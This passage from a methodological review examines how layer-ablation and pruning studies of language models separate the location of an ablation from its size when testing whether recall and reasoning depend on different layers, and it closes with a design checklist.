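Self-repair also varies with position. Layer 35 is the last layer in Qwen3-8B, so no later layer can compensate for its loss. Song and colleagues also removed that layer's 32 attention heads one at a time. Some removals lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points, while most had almost no effect. Since each test removed one head from the same layer, the differences are good evidence that particular heads matter. But those heads could matter for writing any long answer, and a test on GSM8K alone can't distinguish that from reasoning.

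The choice of scoring method is a more serious problem. Song and colleagues scored MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, in three ways. Two compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, and in the third the model writes its answer. Only the earliest layers mattered much under the probability methods, but removing middle and deeper layers also lowered scores substantially when the model wrote its answers. The benchmark and models were the same, so the scoring method alone changed which layers looked important.

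Song and colleagues scored HellaSwag and key-value retrieval by probability but GSM8K by written answers, so the apparent difference in depth between knowledge and reasoning could come from the scoring. MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test that they also scored by probability, partly avoids this problem. Removing middle layers lowered scores somewhat on MathQA but not on HellaSwag. However, the largest drops on MathQA were only 6 to 8 points, so this contrast is much weaker than the one with GSM8K.

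Nepal and colleagues had the models write their answers on both kinds of test. They asked Qwen to reason step by step about mathematics but to answer trivia questions directly and concisely. They gave two of the Llama versions a step-by-step prompt on both tests and still found no critical layers for trivia. The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the tests, although the trivia answers were probably still shorter than the mathematics answers.

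The two studies' conclusions about the effect of further training also differ. Song and colleagues conclude that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across the layers, whereas Nepal and colleagues found that the critical layers stayed the same. Both groups tested a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. Song and colleagues found that it was only slightly more robust in its deeper layers and remained vulnerable in the early and middle ones, which is closer to Nepal and colleagues' finding.

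### Is computation spread over depth?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* offers a different account, in which the second half of a model mostly refines its prediction of the next token. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K. The researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how this changed what each later layer added to the stream:

disturbance = length of (u′ − u) / length of u

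Here u is the vector that the later layer adds in the intact model, and u′ is what it adds after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half disturbed later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's output. They seem to do useful work that other layers don't build on.

Zhang and colleagues used almost the same measure, but found the largest disturbances after skipping middle layers. Both studies found that late layers have little influence on the layers after them, but their results for early layers differ. The studies used different models, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* recorded the maximum disturbance over all tokens and problems, which gives more weight to rare effects.

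In another test, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very end. If late layers produced intermediate results that the model needs later in a solution, skipping them should have done more harm.

However, the text was the same with and without the skip. When a model writes its own solution, skipping a late layer can change the next token, which affects everything it writes afterwards. The result is therefore compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that deeper layers matter more when models write out their answers.

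Harder problems did not appear to use deeper layers either. The researchers calculated a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's importance for later tokens:

d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the importance of layer l. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that models used a similar share of their depth across tasks. Versions of Qwen-2.5 distilled for reasoning did not use significantly more.

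These results are evidence against a general shift to deeper layers for reasoning. They don't rule out special layers for particular tasks, because the average depth can stay the same while the importance of individual layers changes. If the importance of layers 10 and 20 falls and that of layer 15 rises by the same total amount, the depth score may not change.

The depth study also shows why a single-layer sweep can underestimate the importance of late layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half, except the last few, add much shorter vectors relative to the residual stream than layers in the first half do. Skipping one of these second-half layers is therefore usually a smaller perturbation than skipping one in the first half.

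Recall may not be confined to shallow layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) traced predictions through the network and found that the first token of a recalled fact needed more depth than the tokens after it.

*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) supports the opposite view by comparing fast and slow thinking. Activations in the two modes were similar in lower layers and diverged in higher ones, which its authors take as evidence that knowledge depends on lower layers and reasoning on higher ones. But they inferred this from similarity, not ablation. We should expect some divergence in higher layers whatever those layers do, because differences between two runs can accumulate with depth.

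### Layer pruning and growing blocks

Earlier pruning results suggested that models hardly need their deeper layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that Gromov and colleagues (2024) removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, though this did not hold for mathematics. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* that ShortGPT, a 2024 pruning method, kept up to 85% of the original accuracy after removing 20 to 30% of the layers.

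Later work has confirmed that this robustness depends on the test. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) notes that good results on classification tests do not consistently extend to GSM8K, and that earlier researchers largely attributed this gap to the loss of deeper layers.

Pruning results are weak evidence for that explanation, because a researcher who removes a growing block of layers from the end of the network changes both the number and the location of the removed layers. Suppose two networks have eight layers each. In the first, location doesn't matter. Removing up to three layers lowers the score by 2 points per layer, but removing any four lowers it by 36 points because the remaining layers can no longer compensate. In the second, the losses from each layer add up. Removing layer 5 lowers the score by 30 points, and removing any other layer lowers it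 by 2.

| Layers removed | 8 | 7–8 | 6–8 | 5–8 | 5 alone | 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if only the number matters | 2 | 4 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 36 |
| Loss if layer 5 is special | 2 | 4 | 6 | 36 | 30 | 8 |

Only the last two columns show whether layer 5 is special. The growing block gives the same four results in both networks, and because accuracy collapses when the block reaches layer 5, a researcher who saw only those results might conclude that the layer is special in both.

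Song and colleagues replaced output weights in a distilled reasoning model with the corresponding weights from Llama-3.1-8B, layer by layer, starting with the shallowest. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 40 points after the first few replacements, then gradually approached that of Llama. They conclude that the shallow layers are crucial and that later ones matter less. But the first replacements were also the first to mix two models that had been trained differently, and this mixing may have caused much of the damage. Repeating the experiment from the deepest layer would have shown whether accuracy fell steeply because the replaced layers were shallow or because they were replaced first.

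### Why long reasoning is easier to break

A damaged model has many more chances to go wrong when it writes a long solution than when it recalls a fact. If a small disturbance is enough to ruin long reasoning, then reasoning will appear to depend on more layers than recall does, even if no layer is specialized for it.

Wang and colleagues show how large this difference in fragility can be. They pruned Qwen3-8B with ShortGPT and tested it on MMLU and on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that require thousands of tokens of reasoning. Removing 10% of the layers reduced accuracy on AIME24 to nearly zero, while accuracy on MMLU declined only gradually. Both tests used the same pruned models, so neither the number nor the choice of layers removed can explain the difference.

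The pruned models often got stuck repeating the same text. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. In Qwen3-8B, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% after they pruned one layer and to 100% after they pruned two. Further training almost eliminated these loops, but it did not restore the model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

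Wang and colleagues also removed each layer in turn from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Almost every layer mattered on AIME24, and they concluded that reasoning is widely distributed. Nepal and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion after removing single layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself. Both groups removed one layer at a time, so the number of layers removed can't explain the disagreement. The extra training of s1.1-7B might explain it, but Nepal and colleagues found that further training hardly changed which layers were critical. The more likely explanation is that AIME24 requires longer and harder solutions than GSM8K and MATH500.

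The length of an answer could produce both results. Suppose the intact model never makes a mistake, but removing a layer gives it a probability e of making a fatal error at each step. An answer with n steps is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. Let e be 0.5% without layer A and 2% without layer B.

| Steps in the answer | Accuracy without layer A | Accuracy without layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 98% |
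| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 100 | 61% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0% |

Neither layer in this example has any special role in reasoning, but how important each one looks depends on the number of steps. On one-step questions, neither layer looks critical, as on TriviaQA. With 100 steps, layer B stands out, much as layer 23 did on GSM8K. With 1,000 steps, both layers look indispensable, as almost all layers did on AIME24.

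The calculation only shows that fragility could explain the pattern, because real models sometimes notice and correct their errors. If fragility were the whole explanation, the layers that matter most for long answers should also matter most for short ones. A layer that is critical for mathematics but less important than its neighbours for trivia would be evidence of a more specific role.

Even if these layers have a specific role in mathematics, that role may not be reasoning. Nepal and colleagues show their damaged models' answers to a problem about a girl who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and wants to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen's solution had the right steps but gave 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama's solution also had sensible steps but gave 20 / 8 as 4 and 480 / 60 as 96. These are only two examples, but they suggest the layers may matter for arithmetic.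 *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* also identifies arithmetic as a persistent failure after pruning.

### Effects in one direction or both

A double dissociation, in which one ablation harms mainly recall and another mainly reasoning, would be better evidence. In the studies by Song, Nepal and Wang and their colleagues, some removals harm long reasoning much more than recall, but none harms recall and leaves reasoning intact. Early layers don't provide such a case, because in Nepal and colleagues' tests, removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text.

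Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report that disabling the parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they associated with recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the parts they associated with reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Random ablations "of equal size" lowered each by 2%.

The evidence is weak because there were only 30 questions of each kind. A drop of 15 percentage points corresponds to four or five questions, and a single question changes the score by more than the 2% and 3% effects. Fartale and colleagues list 15 of the model's 28 layers as specialized for recall but only three, layers 1, 2 and 18, as specialized for reasoning, so no single control can match both sets in size. Zeroing 15 whole layers would normally ruin a model, so a 2% loss in reasoning suggests that the actual intervention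 was much narrower. The list also contradicts their conclusion that deeper layers do the reasoning, since two of the three reasoning layers are near the input.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of effects in both directions, but for neurons instead of layers. The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of MLP neurons mattered most and replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the question. This lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9 points, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

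The design avoids several problems with comparing TriviaQA and GSM8K. Every ablation covered the same share of neurons, every task required only the next token, and the intact models were about equally accurate in all four domains. Ablating language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points elsewhere. For formal reasoning neurons, the figures were 32.0 and 3.0 points. A difference in dose can't easily explain why ablating each group lowered accuracy mostly in its own domain.

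Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four domains mainly in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons were also common in early ones. Removing a whole layer would therefore damage several abilities at once, and a layer sweep could miss a separation within each layer. Factual knowledge was not one of the four domains, so the study doesn't show whether recall and reasoning use different neurons.

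| Study | Removed or replaced together | Same number in the main comparison? | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | One layer; a growing set in the replacement test | Yes in the sweeps, no in the replacement test | One |
| Nepal and colleagues | One layer | Yes | One |
| Zhang and colleagues | One layer, or a growing set of heads | Yes | Recall not tested |
| *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* | One layer | Yes | No separate test of recall |
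| Wang and colleagues | One or more layers | Yes, between tests | One |
| Fartale and colleagues | Sets of layers, heads and neurons | Apparently not between the two targets | Both, from 60 questions |
| Han and colleagues | 0.1% of MLP neurons | Yes | Both, but factual recall not tested |

### When measures of importance disagree

Researchers can also reach different conclusions about the same model because they measure a layer's importance differently. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* compared three measures on questions containing typos and similar noise. Sensitivity is how much the noise changes a layer's activations. Causality is how often restoring the clean activations at that layer corrects the answer. Capacity for repair is how much accuracy improves after training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in a window of layers around that layer.

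In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the two models in the main comparison where patching worked reliably, sensitivity and causality were negatively correlated across layers, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. The layers that the noise changed most were usually those where restoration helped least. Because neighbouring layers behave alike, each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent data points, so the negative direction is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

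The best layers for an adapter were different again. In Llama-3-8B, an adapter in layers 5 to 9 lowered accuracy on noisy GSM8K questions by 6.4 points, while one in layers 27 to 31 raised it by 1.1 points. Both windows contained five layers. The researchers conclude that the layers picked out by patching are the worst places for an adapter, but the results for Llama support this better than those for Phi-3.5. In Phi-3.5, patching also picked out the early layers, yet adapters in the first two windows lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 0.9 points, compared with 5.3 points in layers 10 to 14.

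How large this damage was depended on both the dose and the test. In the middle of Phi-3.5, the loss was 2.8 points when the adapter covered three layers, 5.3 when it covered five, and 7.8 when it covered seven. On MMLU, which requires only a short answer, the five-layer adapter in layers 10 to 14 lowered the score by 1.8 points instead of 5.3. The researchers suggest that damage builds up as a model writes a longer answer, although they tested no tasks of intermediate length.

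An adapter in Phi-3.5 appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points when answers were limited to 100 tokens, but lowered it by 3.5 points when the limit was 512. The shorter limit had cut off many solutions, which the scoring software then counted as empty, and this favored adapters that led to shorter answers. Layer removal could cause the opposite error. If removing a layer makes a model write longer solutions, a tight limit will make that layer look more important for reasoning than it is.

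## How should an experiment separate location from dose?

Many experiments so far have varied only the location of an ablation, only its dose, or both at once. A crossed design separates the effects of location and dose by testing every dose at every location.

### The crossed design

An experimenter could divide a 24-layer network into early, middle and late thirds, ablate one, two and four layers within each third, and measure the damage in points. Each result should be an average over several sets of layers, because a single set may contain a critical layer. Each third has 8 single layers, 28 pairs and 70 sets of four, so testing every set in all three thirds would take only 318 ablations. The results here are invented.

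| Location | 1 layer ablated | 2 layers ablated | 4 layers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Middle third | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Late third | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Early layers did more damage than late layers in every comparison between equal numbers of layers, by 4 points to 1, 9 to 2, and 20 to 5. A researcher who had compared only four late layers with one early layer would have seen 5 points of damage from the late layers and 4 from the early one, and might have concluded that late layers matter more.

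We can describe the whole table with a simple model, in which each term is a deviation from the overall average of 6.7 points:

D = location + count + location × count

Ablations in the early third average 11 points, so the location term is +4.3. Ablations of four layers average 12.3 points, so the count term is +5.7. Adding both terms to the overall mean of 6.7 predicts 16.7 points for ablating four early layers. The actual figure is 20, so the location × count interaction is +3.3.

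The interaction means that the effect of location depends on how many layers the experimenter ablates. The gap between the early and late thirds is 3 points with one layer ablated, 7 with two and 15 with four, so no single number describes how much more the early layers matter.

The growing gap doesn't prove that the layers affect one another. If every early layer always did 4 points of damage and every late layer 1, the gap would still grow from 3 points for one layer to 6 for two and 12 for four. Only damage beyond the sum of the individual effects, such as 20 points instead of 16 for four early layers, comes from joint effects. The interaction also depends on the scale. Early layers did 4, 4.5 and 4 times as much damage as late ones, so on a log scale there would be almost no interaction between these two thirds. But the order of the three locations is the same at every count, and it would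 stay the same on any scale where more damage gets a higher value.

Published studies often contain one column of such a table, as when Borobia and colleagues removed components from each third of Falcon-H1. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) is another example. Its main experiment patched activations in layers 3 to 5 of a 12-layer language model, and a later check repeated the patch in each of four three-layer bands. The effects on the logit difference were +0.447, +0.388, +0.443 and +0.133, from the earliest band to the latest. Two bands had slightly larger effects than layers 3 to 5, which might have seemed special from the main experiment alone. Because the check used only one band width, we can't tell whether the last band would also be weakest at other doses.

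*Six Layers Less* (2026) removed six layers at a time from the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, testing 50 random sets drawn from layers 1 to 15. The increase in transcription errors varied greatly between sets. Because every set had six layers, the number removed can't explain that variation, although spacing and depth might.

### An early example in an image network

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) varied both location and dose in VGG-19, an image network with 16 convolutional layers, each made up of filters that detect small patterns. Because VGG-19 has no skip connections, they disabled 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the filters in one layer at a time instead of removing whole layers, and plotted the results for 10% and 25%. They disabled filters in groups of similar ones, using each filter in the layer once as the starting point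 for a group, and averaged the damage over all the groups.

Layers 33 and 46 stood out as the most important whether 10% or 25% of the filters were disabled, though they stood out more at 10%. The layer numbers run past 16 because they include steps such as normalization. Disabling filters in layers 7, 17 and 20 did much more damage at 25% than at 10%, while the effect for layer 40 hardly changed. Testing only the 10% dose would not have revealed how vulnerable layers 7, 17 and 20 become.

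Disabling the same share of filters in two layers can remove different numbers of filters, as Meyes and colleagues acknowledge. Layer 7 has 128 filters and layer 33 has 512, so disabling 25% of layer 7 removes only 32 filters, while disabling 10% of layer 33 removes 51. Comparing layers 33, 40 and 46 avoids this problem because all three have 512 filters. But similar filters may act as backups for one another, so disabling groups of them may have done more damage than disabling random groups of the same size would have.

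### What each control answers

The crossed design controls the number of layers. Other differences between the sets may need their own controls, depending on the claim.

| Held equal | Explanation ruled out | What can still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | One set was larger | Depth, spacing, perturbation size, identity |
| Number and depth | One set lay in a more fragile region | Spacing, perturbation size, identity |
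| Number, depth and spacing | Neighbouring layers compounded each other's damage | Perturbation size, identity |
| All of these and perturbation size | One ablation moved the residual stream further | Identity, including what the layers compute |

Spacing matters because neighbouring layers interact most. In a curve fitted by Su and colleagues, the extra damage from removing two groups of layers together fell to about 37% of its previous value with every 2.9 layers of distance between them in Gemma-3-4B and every 6.4 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Besides matching the spacing of targets and controls, an experimenter can vary it by testing both adjacent and scattered sets of each size. However, if a third of the model contains only eight layers, four layers within it can't be far apart. Even layers 1, 3, 5 and 7 are close enough to interact.

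*The Structural Scalpel* (2025) takes the opposite view of spacing. It removes one continuous block, arguing that removing scattered layers severely disrupts the flow of information. Its method then tunes the model, and this repair may explain the disagreement. When Su and colleagues replaced each removed run of layers with a linear map fitted to imitate it, the best single block was optimal or within 5% of optimal in 13 of 18 tests. A single map can capture much of the interaction between the layers it replaces.

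To compare perturbation sizes, it helps to measure the dose that each ablation actually delivered. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) removed different numbers of directions at two layers of a model and then trained a probe to read a one-bit variable. After two, four or eight directions were removed, the probe scored 0.59 to 0.61 at layer 32, near chance, but 0.91 to 1.00 at layer 24. Removing the same number of directions was therefore a much weaker dose at layer 24. At both layers, removing eight directions also left the variable slightly more readable than removing four.

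An experiment should use the same ablation method throughout, although layer rankings may hold across methods. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), zero and mean ablation ranked layers similarly but did different amounts of damage.

### When matching goes too far

Each added control narrows the question the experiment can answer. If the control layers are at the same depth as the targets, the experiment can show whether the targets matter more than other layers at that depth, but not whether depth itself matters.

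Suppose that ablating layers 2 and 3 of the invented network does 9 points of damage, as does ablating layers 5 and 6. A researcher who uses one pair as the control for the other will find no difference, and can fairly conclude that neither pair is special among the early layers. The researcher can't conclude that location doesn't matter, because ablating two late layers does only 2 points of damage.

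The layer-matched control heads in *Thought Anchors* have the same limit. They can show whether receiver heads matter more than other heads in the same layers, but not whether late heads matter more than early ones. Similarly, Henry's corrected control gives no reason to prefer handoff layers to others at the same depth, but it leaves open whether later ablations work better than earlier ones.

Matching perturbation size can also remove a real effect. An early layer might matter because it writes a vector with a large norm that later layers depend on. A size-matched control would then hide part of why that layer matters.

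Researchers can adjust for depth statistically instead of matching on it, which keeps layers of all depths in the analysis. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested whether a score calculated for each layer predicts how well steering works there. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. With layer number held constant, the correlation was 0.51 across 130 cases. But this adjustment removes only a straight-line effect of depth, so an abrupt change after the first layer could still distort the result.

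The same study shuffled the steering results within each family of cases 10,000 times, and no shuffle gave a correlation as strong as the real one. This doesn't rule out depth as an explanation for the correlation, because shuffling also breaks any link between steering and depth.

### Averaging over sets of every size

A crossed design groups layers into broad regions. To give each layer its own score, a researcher can average the damage it adds over ablations of every size. Imagine removing all the layers one at a time in a random order and recording how much damage each adds when its turn comes. A layer's Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is its average over all possible orders:

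φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ D(S and i) − D(S) ]

Here n is the number of layers in the network, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain layer i. The last bracket is the extra damage from removing i after the layers in S have been removed. The fraction is the share of removal orders in which exactly the layers in S come before i. There are n! possible orders, and in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of them the layers in S come first, in any order, followed by i and then the remaining layers, in any order.

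Each layer is ablated first, second, third and so on equally often. All layers therefore get the same mixture of doses, so a difference between two Shapley values can't come from testing one layer in larger sets.

In an invented network with three layers, A and B can partly replace each other. Removing A or B alone does 2 points of damage, and removing C alone does 6. Removing A and B together does 10, removing C with either A or B does 8, and removing all three does 16. The table shows how much damage each layer adds in each order of removal.

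| Order of removal | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Single removals would have made C look three times as important as A. The Shapley values are much closer because they include cases where A's backup is missing. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) points out that if the damage from the layers added up, a given layer would add the same amount of damage whatever the order of removal, and its Shapley value would equal the damage from removing it alone.

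The three values sum to 16, the damage from removing everything. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses Shapley values to share credit among language models working together, lists this as one of four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The other three are that interchangeable members get equal credit, a member that never changes the result gets none, and when two games are added together, each member's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.

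The main drawback is running time. A network of 24 layers has 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible sets of layers, and testing them all at one second each would take 194 days. Testing only the sets of six would take 134,596 ablations, or about 37 hours, but would no longer average over different doses.

Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2026), in *TACTICL*, were able to do the full calculation for TabPFNv2, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, because it has only 12 layers. They tested all 4,096 sets of layers on 47 datasets. Deleting layer 0 did the most harm on average, but the values varied so much between datasets that no single ranking of the layers fitted every dataset.

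The ranking also depended on the intervention. When Koshil and colleagues replaced layers with small trained networks instead of deleting them, layers 0 to 2 were safe to replace, and layer 11 was the one to keep. They suggest that a layer can do something crucial but simple enough for a small network to imitate, so deleting the layer does much more damage than replacing it.

For larger models, researchers can sample random orders. Two hundred orders of 24 layers require at most 4,800 ablations, and each order provides one measurement for every layer. Quadrupling the number of orders halves the sampling error.

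Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, studied two Llama 3 models and Mixtral 8x7B, treating attention parts and MLPs as separate layers. They took stronger shortcuts, removing at most four layers at a time, and only neighbouring ones. For the smaller Llama model, which has 64 such layers, this reduces the number of ablations from 2^64 to about 250. The three most important layers accounted for 29% to 38% of the total value, depending on the model, and were usually at or near the start.

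With these shortcuts, the values describe the loss of small blocks, in which interactions are strongest, instead of an average over sets of all sizes. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi acknowledge that leaving out larger ablations inflates the values. It can also change the ranking, although they maintain that the ranking stays accurate. If removing A and B together did 14 points of damage in the example above, and removing all three layers did 20, A and B would each have a Shapley value of 7 and overtake C, but single removals would still put C first.

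Even an exact Shapley value doesn't show how a layer's effect varies. Layer A has a value of 5, but removing it adds either 2 or 8 points of damage, depending on whether B is still there. A layer whose removal always added 5 points would have the same value. Large ablations can also lower the average, because removing another layer from a model already performing at chance adds almost no damage. Reporting a separate average for each number of layers already removed would show how the effect changes with dose.

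### Analysing the results

Experimenters should choose the layer sets, the doses and the main measure before they see the main results. Otherwise they can pick whichever dose makes a favoured layer stand out, such as 10% instead of 25% for layers 33 and 46 of VGG-19. A pilot run can help them find doses that lower the model's performance without reducing it to the minimum.

Researchers who choose the target layers by their effect should choose them on one dataset and test them on another. Removing three layers from Koshil and colleagues' 12-layer model gives 220 possible versions. On half of the datasets, the best version did at least as well as the full model. But Koshil and colleagues identified the best versions from the same test scores, so some may have scored best by luck. For their practical method, they chose the layers on separate search data.

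Testing on new data of the same kind can rule out luck, but it doesn't show that the result applies to other tasks. Su and colleagues chose layers to remove using some passages from Wikipedia and measured perplexity on others. With the layers chosen by two search methods removed, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 24% to 28% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the same number of deep layers instead left scores of 67.1% and 68.4%. These middle layers mattered little for predicting Wikipedia text but were essential for answering exam questions, so a localization claim should specify the task.

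A test of a general claim about language models should count each model once. In Henry's comparison with random windows, the handoff layers won 169 of 221 cases. If those cases were independent coin tosses, the chance of at least 169 wins would be far below one in a billion. But the cases came from only 13 models, and the handoff layers won a majority of cases in 10 of them. Thirteen tosses of a fair coin give ten or more heads about 4.6% of the time, so the evidence is much weaker than it would be if all 221 cases were independent.

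Repeated training runs are also useful because the damage from an ablation can vary between them. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* reports that ablating one layer caused damage of 2.38 in one training run and 0.71 in another, with the same architecture and ablation method.

### Testing for no difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that two sets of layers matter equally, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test can provide evidence that any difference is negligible. The researcher first sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would still be negligible. In the usual test, the researcher then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. These invented results use a margin of 2 points in either direction.

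| Difference in damage | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −4.0 to 6.0 | Unclear |
| 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | Equivalent |
| 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.8 | Probably a real difference, but negligible |
| 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | Larger than the margin |

An ordinary significance test would give "no significant difference" in both of the first two cases, but only the second shows that any difference is small.

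Kousar and Zia based their margin of 0.10 percentage points partly on how much their control varied. In MambaVision-T, the damage from different shuffles of the same block's perturbation had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points. But removing a block of MambaVision-B caused an average of 0.11 points of damage, barely more than the margin. They later added a margin relative to the damage, but they treat that test as descriptive because they chose the margin after seeing the first results.

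Equivalence also means little when both scores are at the floor or ceiling. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, all eight matched comparisons on one measure gave exactly 0.000 on both sides. Because the differences had no variance, the paper treats the equivalence test as undefined rather than passed.

### Designs that cannot separate the two

Altering a growing block of layers, as some pruning experiments do, changes the number of layers and their depth together. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) used a better design, which divided Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four layers and altered a small share of the neurons in one group at a time. Errors on grammar tests rose most when the group was early, and the number of layers cannot explain this because every group had four. The study also used a growing block, but only from the first group onward. Growing a second block backwards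 from the last group would allow a comparison of, for example, the first four groups and the last four.

Removing layers from least to most important has a similar problem, because each new layer is also expected to matter more than the last. In *Six Layers Less*, errors jumped when the researchers removed a seventh layer. They then tried ten different layers as the seventh, and even the least harmful choice raised the damage to 2.6 times that of the original six, so one badly chosen layer can't explain the jump. But they had selected the first six because removing them did little harm, which makes almost any seventh layer look bad by comparison.

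Removing every component of one type can't isolate the effect of type if the types differ in number or, as in MambaVision, in depth. A study also can't separate location from dose if all its target sets are larger than its control sets.

### A short checklist

1. State whether the claim is about depth, particular layers or a type of component, and name the task.
2. Fix the layer sets, doses and main measure in advance, using a pilot run to avoid the floor.
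3. Test every location at the same doses, with at least two doses.
4. Use several layer sets for each combination, and test critical layers such as the first one separately.
5. Match spacing, but match depth only if the claim is about particular layers and not about depth.
6. Use one ablation method, measure the perturbation size and check that the ablation removed the intended information.
7. Select target layers on one dataset and test them on another.
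8. For a general claim, count models instead of individual cases.
9. Before claiming that location makes no difference, run an equivalence test.
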